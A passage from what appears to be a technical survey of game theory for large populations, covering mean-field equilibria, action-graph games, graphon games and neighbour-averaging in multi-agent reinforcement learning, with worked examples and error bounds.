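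Another remedy is to limit how strongly players affect one another. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) assumes that the Lipschitz constant of the movements times the number of rounds stays below a fixed bound, so players must affect one another less in longer games. If that bound is 1, an error in a 20-round game can grow by about 5% per round, and by no more than a factor of 2.7 overall.

Neither condition makes an equilibrium easy to compute, since the second hardness result above holds even when movements are independent. One natural method is to start with a guess at the path, find the best strategy against it, work out the path this strategy produces, and repeat. This method converges to a unique equilibrium if the loop is a contraction, meaning each repetition brings any two guesses closer together.

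Guo and Laurière give a condition that guarantees this, and call it restrictive. Every path must have a unique best strategy against it, and that strategy must change only slightly when the path changes. With two states, two actions and eleven rounds, the strategy can change by at most about one 1.4-millionth of the change in the path. But a unique best strategy never randomizes, and a strategy that never randomizes can't change gradually, so the theorem covers only games in which the same strategy is best whatever the others do.

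Many algorithms avoid this problem by adding a bonus for randomizing, which makes the best strategy change smoothly. But they find an equilibrium of a slightly different game, and Yardim and colleagues note that the guarantees hold only if the bonus is large.

Monotonicity is less restrictive. Let r(s, a, ν) be the payoff from action a in state s when ν gives the share of players in each combination of state and action. Lasry and Lions's condition requires movements that don't depend on other players, and

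Σ (r(s, a, ν) − r(s, a, ν′))·(ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a)) < 0

for any two different sets of shares ν and ν′, with the sum taken over all states and actions. Roughly, payoffs must fall where the crowd grows. Mguni, Jennings and Munoz de Cote (2018), in *Decentralised Learning in Systems with Many, Many Strategic Agents*, give the example of users sharing radio frequencies. Under this condition, every mean-field equilibrium has the same path. But it excludes fashions, conventions and other situations in which people want to do what others do, as well as the epidemic above.

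In *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026) need only a weak version of the condition, which allows the sum to be zero and allows several equilibria. If players' movements don't depend on others and payoffs are Lipschitz, their algorithm computes an equilibrium in polynomial time without a bonus for randomizing. Its error falls like one over the square root of the number of iterations, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many iterations. They also give an example in which the error falls no faster than this.

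Some games are tractable without monotonicity or contraction. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2025) covers games in which players affect one another only through a few totals or averages, such as a market price. Under mild assumptions, its algorithms always converge to a stationary equilibrium.

Monotonicity can also control errors over long periods. *Particle system approximation of Nash equilibria in large games* (2025) uses it to bound the error of a simulated population uniformly over time, without requiring weak interactions. *Long-time and large-population limits of displacement monotone linear-quadratic Nash systems* (2026) shows that, for one class of games, the large-population and long-time limits can be taken in either order with the same result. Those games have continuous states and quadratic costs, so the theorem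 doesn't apply directly to games whose players are either healthy or infected.

### Which equilibrium a large finite game approaches

The results so far start from a mean-field equilibrium and show how well it works in a finite game. We can also start from the exact equilibria of finite games and study what they approach as N grows. *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* (2015) points out that this is harder, because players in the finite game may watch and react to one another, while in the limit they need only the predicted shares.

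The answer matters most when there are several mean-field equilibria. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018) analyses a two-state model in which the mean-field game can have several equilibria but the N-player game has only one. In a related model from *On non-uniqueness in mean field games* (2019), players choose how quickly to switch between two states, and each wants to be in the state that most others are in. They also switch at random at a background rate. When this rate is below 1/2, there may be several mean-field equilibria, but the equilibria of the finite games approach only one of them.

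The other mean-field equilibria may still be approximate equilibria for players who see only their own state. But if players can see everyone's state and respond optimally, a modeller who stops at the first mean-field equilibrium they find may have one that large finite games never approach.

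## Combining groups, networks and averages

Graphical games suit groups in which each player is affected by only a few others, and anonymous games suit groups in which everybody affects a player in the same way. Many groups fit neither description. In a town with 15 bread sellers and 15 cheese sellers, each trader's choice of market may matter to all the others, so a modeller can't leave out any links. But a bread seller avoids other bread sellers and likes to be near cheese sellers, so her payoff depends on how many of each are at her market, not just on the total number of traders there.

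Four methods use partial structure of this kind. One keeps exact counts, and the other three use averages.

### Counting players at related actions

In *Action-Graph Games*, Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat represent a game as a graph whose nodes are actions instead of players. Each player picks one of the actions open to her. Her payoff depends on that action and on how many players picked each action linked to it, so everyone who picks the same action gets the same payoff.

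The market game has four actions: selling bread at North, bread at South, cheese at North and cheese at South. The table for selling bread at North has an entry for each number of other bread sellers there, from 0 to 14, and each number of cheese sellers, from 0 to 15. That makes 240 entries, or 960 for all four actions, compared with 32 billion in the full payoff table. In general, a game with n players and m actions, each affected by at most I actions, has at most

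m · (n − 1 + I)! / ((n − 1)! · I!)

payoffs. For fixed I, this is polynomial in n.

The representation is exact if players of the same type are interchangeable. How much space it saves depends on the number of types. The table below is for 30 traders divided into types of equal size, where every type affects every trader.

| Types | Traders per type | Payoffs in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
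| 2 | 15 | 960 |
| 5 | 6 | about 144,000 |
| 15 | 2 | about 287 million |
| 30 | 1 | about 32 billion |

The first row is a symmetric game and the last is the full payoff table.

Jiang and colleagues shorten the tables further by adding points that hold totals. In one example, firms decide whether to open a coffee shop on one of 25 city blocks. A shop's payoff depends on how many shops are on its own block, on adjacent blocks and elsewhere, so three totals replace 25 counts. With 80 firms, the tables contain about 2 million payoffs. Players can also have different tastes. Each has her own actions and tables, but the tables use shared totals, as in an anonymous game.

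### Expected payoffs and measured speed-ups

To compute the expected payoff from an action, Jiang and colleagues merge all the actions that don't affect that payoff into a single action, "elsewhere". They then build the distribution of the counts one player at a time, using the method for anonymous games. For a bread seller considering North, there are at most 240 combinations of counts and 29 other traders to add, so the calculation takes at most 6,960 updates. The running time is always polynomial in the size of the tables.

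Jiang and colleagues tested this with the Govindan–Wilson algorithm, which starts from a modified game with a known equilibrium and gradually changes it back into the original. They ran one version with full payoff tables and another with action graphs. Both versions follow the same path to the same equilibrium, so any difference in speed comes from the representation.

In one test game, people choose among 13 combinations of field and level of education. With six players, the action-graph version was about 100 times faster than the full-table version. With more than six, the full-table version ran out of memory, while the action-graph version solved 16-player games in 24 minutes on average. The machines had 2 gigabytes of memory, but even 64 gigabytes could hold the full table for at most eight players.

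In a two-action game, the savings appear only with more players, since the full table for 16 players has only about a million entries. The full table was faster for very small games because it needs less bookkeeping.

### When action-graph games are hard

If expected payoffs can be computed quickly, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method makes approximate correlated equilibria easy to compute. Jiang and colleagues note that the original version could fail to find an exact equilibrium, a flaw that Stein and co-authors discovered and fixed. Finding a Nash equilibrium, however, is PPAD-complete in general. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2008) identifies which restrictions make it easier.

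Every such game has an equilibrium in which all players of the same type use the same strategy, so a search in the market game needs to cover only two probabilities, one for bread sellers and one for cheese sellers. By the rounding argument for trees, a grid with 290 steps is fine enough for an error of 0.1, which leaves about 85,000 pairs of probabilities to check.

For games with many actions, an algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues passes tables through the action graph, much as TreeNash passes them through a graph of players. It finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε if the number of types, the degree of the action graph and its treewidth are all bounded.

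If the number of types can grow, the problem is PPAD-complete even when each player has two actions and the action graph consists of small trees. The proof starts from a hard graphical game and makes copies of its players. To copy player i, it adds a helper and a copier. The helper receives 1 for playing 1 if i plays 1, and receives 1 for playing 0 if the copier plays 1. The copier gains from playing 1 if the helper plays 1, and loses from playing 1 if the helper plays 0.

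If the copier played 1 more often than i, the helper would choose action 0, and the copier would then never play 1. If the copier played 1 less often than i, the helper would choose action 1, and the copier would then always play 1. The copier must therefore play 1 with the same probability as i.

The helper's two actions are separate points in the action graph, so no line connects i's actions to the copier's. The proof uses copies in place of the original players, which breaks a tangled network into small trees. A game with a simple action graph can therefore still be hard, because the graph doesn't show which actions belong to the same player.

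The problem is also PPAD-complete with a single type if the treewidth can grow, but the proof requires many actions. A two-action game with one type is symmetric, and binary search finds a pure equilibrium.

### One average per group

With 5,000 traders of each type, the market game's exact tables have about 100 million entries. A mean-field calculation with several groups replaces each count with an expected share. If we list payoffs at 11 values of each share, the tables for K groups have 2K·11^K entries, regardless of the number of players. This is 484 entries for two groups and about 1.6 million for five. If players respond only to the overall share, 22K entries are enough.

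The basic mean-field bound extends directly. Suppose a payoff has Lipschitz constants L_1 and L_2 in the shares of two groups with N_1 and N_2 members. The error is then at most

L_1/(2√N_1) + L_2/(2√N_2).

If both constants are 1 and the groups have 10,000 and 25 members, the bound is 0.005 + 0.1. Nearly all of it comes from the smaller group, so a few influential players, such as large banks, can make the calculation inaccurate even in a large population.

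A further error arises because members of a group are rarely identical. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, bound both errors for games played over a fixed number of rounds. In the homogenization step, they divide the players into groups and give all members of a group the same payoffs and the same chances of moving between states. They then replace each group's actual shares with expected ones and solve the resulting mean-field game. Each player in the original game uses the strategy found for her group.

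Suppose that players respond only to the population's overall shares, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the players differ only in a characteristic θ_i that affects their payoffs. If the strategies are an equilibrium of the mean-field game, the average gain from deviating in the true game is at most

C_1·√(K/N) + C_2·√((1/N)·Σ_i (θ_i − c_i)²),

where N is the number of players, K is the number of groups and c_i is the average characteristic in player i's group. The first term is the mean-field error and the second is the heterogeneity error. The constants depend on the number of rounds, among other things, because errors can grow from one round to the next.

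Adding groups increases the first term and reduces the second. The table below is for 1,000 players whose characteristics are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with both constants set to 1.

| Groups | Mean-field error | Heterogeneity error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.289 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.096 | 0.151 |
| 7 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.141 | 0.014 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.003 | 0.319 |

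Seven groups give the lowest total. The best number grows roughly like N^(1/3) here, and more slowly when states and actions are continuous.

Cont and Hu show that, in large populations, choosing the groups is almost the same problem as K-means clustering, which divides data points into K groups that are as compact as possible. For smaller populations, they give an exact optimization program that also accounts for the mean-field term. Both approaches minimize the bound, but this may not minimize the players' actual gains from deviating.

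The first term probably overstates how much extra groups increase the error. In one of Cont and Hu's examples, firms have one of two cost levels and affect one another only through a market price, which depends on their average output. When the two types are equally common, treating them separately raises the mean-field part of the bound by 41%, but the grouping doesn't change the random variation in average output. The bound rises because it adds up the groups' errors, even though independent errors partly cancel.

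Like many mean-field results, this one bounds only the average gain. With a single group in the table above, the typical distance from the group's average is 0.289, but players at the extremes are 0.5 away.

Members of a group may also act together. Subramanian, Kumar and Mahajan (2023), in *Mean-field games among teams*, study a fixed number of teams, such as ride-sharing companies in the same city, and require that no team can gain by changing all its members' strategies at once. In a three-player example, when the opponent keeps to his first action, two teammates get 3 each if both choose their first action, 1 each if both choose their second and nothing if they differ. If both choose their second action, neither gains by switching alone, but both gain by switching together. A team's influence doesn't shrink as its membership grows, so the usual argument that no single player can affect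 the averages doesn't apply to a team.

### Graphon games

Dividing people into groups works poorly when their connections vary gradually, for example with age or income. Parise and Ozdaglar proposed a smooth alternative in *Graphon games* (2018). Each player has a label α between 0 and 1. A graphon is a symmetric function W(α, β) that gives the strength of the connection between players with labels α and β, or the probability that a link joins them. If players with label β choose action 1 with probability p(β), a player with label α faces the total

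z(α) = ∫ W(α, β)·p(β) dβ,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Her payoff depends only on her own action and z(α). If W is constant, everyone faces the same total and the game is an ordinary mean-field game. If W is constant within blocks, the game has one average per group.

Suppose people decide whether to go out during an epidemic. Staying at home has a payoff of 0.8, and going out has a payoff of 1 − z, where z is the number of a person's contacts who go out, divided by the number of other people. Let W(α, β) = αβ, so people with higher labels have more contacts. In equilibrium, everyone with a label below some cut-off t goes out. For a person at the cut-off, z = t·(t²/2). This must equal 0.2 for both actions to have the same payoff, so t is about 0.74. The 26% of people with the most contacts stay at home.

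An ordinary mean-field calculation would use the average link probability of 1/4 for everyone, which would give each person a 0.8 probability of going out. The most connected person would then face z = 0.4 and could gain 0.16 by always staying at home, and adding people doesn't reduce this error.

Storing W as a table with 20 blocks takes 210 numbers, while a network of 10,000 people has about 50 million possible links. If W changes by at most c per unit of either label, using the value at the centre of each block gives each link probability to within c/20.

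The error of the graphon approximation is at most L/(2√N) if the labels are random, links form independently with probability W, and everyone uses the graphon strategy. For a player with label α, each of the N other players then has probability z(α) of being a contact who chooses action 1, independently of the rest. The basic mean-field bound therefore still applies, and it covers the randomness of the network as well as that of the actions.

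Parise and Ozdaglar proved that equilibria of graphon games approximate those of games on large networks sampled from the graphon. Later work established similar convergence for games over time, according to *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025). A modeller who knows only one network must also estimate the graphon W from it, which is the subject of *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025).

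*Learning Regularized Monotone Graphon Mean-Field Games* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proves that an equilibrium exists in a game with finitely many rounds and actions if W, the payoffs and the movements between states are all continuous. It also gives an algorithm for games that satisfy a weak monotonicity condition and include a bonus for randomizing. Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm's error after T iterations is of order 1/√T if it is given the value of each action. If it estimates these values from N sampled players over K plays of the game, the error has an additional term of order 1/√K + 1/N.

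All this requires a dense network, in which the number of contacts per player grows in proportion to the population. If each player still has four neighbours as the population grows, the share of possible links that exist falls to zero, and so does W. Rings, square grids and trees with four or fewer neighbours per player all have this same limit, so the graphon can't be used to tell them apart. In the limiting game, no player affects any other.

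### Averaging over neighbours

We can keep the network and have each player respond to her own neighbours' average action. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang et al., 2018) introduced an influential version for software agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent estimates Q, the long-run payoff from each action in each situation. If Q depended on each of d neighbours' actions separately, an agent in a two-action game would have to learn 2^(d+1) values per situation.

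*Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the simplification. It treats the payoff as the average of separate payoffs from each neighbour, then replaces the neighbours by a single imaginary one who plays their average action ā:

Q(s, a, a_1, …, a_d) = (1/d)·Σ_k Q(s, a, a_k) ≈ Q(s, a, ā).

Here s is the situation, a is the agent's own action and a_k is neighbour k's.

With two actions, replacing the neighbours by their average loses nothing. If a share ā of them play 1, the sum equals (1 − ā)·Q(s, a, 0) + ā·Q(s, a, 1), whichever neighbours they are, so four numbers per situation are enough. The error comes from assuming that each neighbour contributes a separate, equally weighted payoff, which excludes, for instance, a project that needs two contributors. An agent that learns a separate value for each possible ā needs 2(d + 1) numbers and can represent such thresholds,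 but it still treats all its neighbours alike.

Each agent then chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), so a larger β makes it favour the better action more strongly. But the agent responds to its neighbours' average from the previous round, which can cause delays, as *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) points out. If agents on a ring all want to differ from their neighbours and all start at action 0, a large β makes nearly all of them switch to 1, then back to 0, and so on.

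Later methods changed which players' actions are taken into account. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended the approach to populations with several types. In *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a player responds to the distribution of players in nearby states, so her neighbours change as players move. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) deals with agents that see only part of their surroundings, and averages over only the more important neighbours.

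### Why sparse networks defeat averaging

A better choice of neighbours doesn't remove the random variation in a small neighbourhood. If d neighbours choose independently, the basic mean-field bound on the error in a player's payoff becomes

L/(2√d).

With L = 1, the bound is 0.25 for four neighbours and 0.05 for 100. It doesn't include the number of players in the whole network.

The actual error doesn't shrink as the network grows either. If a million shops play the entry game, each competing only with its four neighbours, a shop could gain 0.03125 by deviating from the mean-field solution, the same as with five firms. If all million shops competed in one market, the gain would be about a ten-millionth.

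For small neighbourhoods, we can avoid this error by keeping the exact distribution of the count, since four neighbours give only five possible counts. But the result will still be wrong if a player's neighbours behave differently from the population as a whole.

Suppose players stand in a ring, and each one's payoff is the share of her two neighbours who choose the opposite action. If the number of players is even, the actions 0 and 1 can alternate around the ring. Everyone then gets the highest possible payoff of 1, so this is an equilibrium. The average action in the whole ring is 1/2, but each player's neighbours both choose the action opposite to hers, so their average is either 0 or 1.

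A mean-field calculation with a single average of 1/2 makes everyone indifferent, so all the players toss fair coins. This is an exact equilibrium too, but each player expects only 1/2. In an anonymous game, we could also assign half of the indifferent players to each action. On a ring, the result depends on which half:

| Actions around a ring of 100 | Average action | Payoffs | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
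| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1/2 | 1 for everyone | Yes |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … | 1/2 | 1/2 for everyone | Yes |
| Fifty 0s, then fifty 1s | 1/2 | 0 for 96 players, 1/2 for four | No |

In the last row, any of the 96 players could raise her payoff from 0 to 1 by switching. The average action is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from it whether everybody is doing as well as possible or nearly everybody wants to switch.

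*An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a model of learning on a network. An exact analysis would have to track correlations between neighbours' actions, which is generally intractable in large populations. The paper instead assumes that a player's neighbours act independently, given the population's average strategy. This assumption fails on the alternating ring, where knowing a player's action is enough to know what both her neighbours do.

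Having more neighbours doesn't necessarily bring their average action closer to the overall average. Suppose 1,000 players form two equal camps, and each wants to differ from everyone in the other camp. If one camp plays 0 and the other plays 1, the overall average is 1/2, but each player's 500 neighbours all choose the same action. This equilibrium can be represented by a separate average for each camp, or by a graphon that equals 1 between the camps and 0 within them. Separate averages for odd and even positions would do the same for the ring, but the modeller would have to know the pattern in advance. Algorithms for graphical games don't require this knowledge, and the one by Elkind and colleagues finds all the equilibria on a ring in polynomial time.

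### Treating hubs and the periphery separately

In many real networks, a few people have thousands of contacts and most have only a handful. *Learning Mean Field Games on Sparse Graphs* (2024) uses a graphex, an extension of the graphon to sparse networks, to divide such a network into a highly connected core and a weakly connected periphery. As the network grows, random variation averages out in the neighbourhoods of core players, so each of them can respond to a predictable average. Peripheral players still have few neighbours, so the method treats the mix of actions among those neighbours as random.

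Suppose a peripheral player has three neighbours, who each independently choose action 1 with probability 0.2. She gets 1 if at least one of them chooses action 1 and 0 otherwise. The chance that none does is 51%, so her expected payoff is 0.49. Replacing the random share of neighbours who choose action 1 with its mean, 0.2, would give her a payoff of 1, because any positive share counts as at least one neighbour.

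If peripheral players with the same number of neighbours share a payoff table, the table for players with k neighbours has 2(k + 1) entries. The tables for one to ten neighbours then have 130 entries in total, however many players there are.

Players with an intermediate number of neighbours belong to neither the core nor the periphery. The method leaves them out because their share of the population and their influence on others both become negligible in the limit, but they may still be numerous in a network of realistic size. If the cutoff for the periphery is ten neighbours, a player with 20 has too many to belong to it, yet averaging over those 20 can still cause a payoff error of up to 0.11 when L = 1. The method also needs a highly connected core, which a ring doesn't have.
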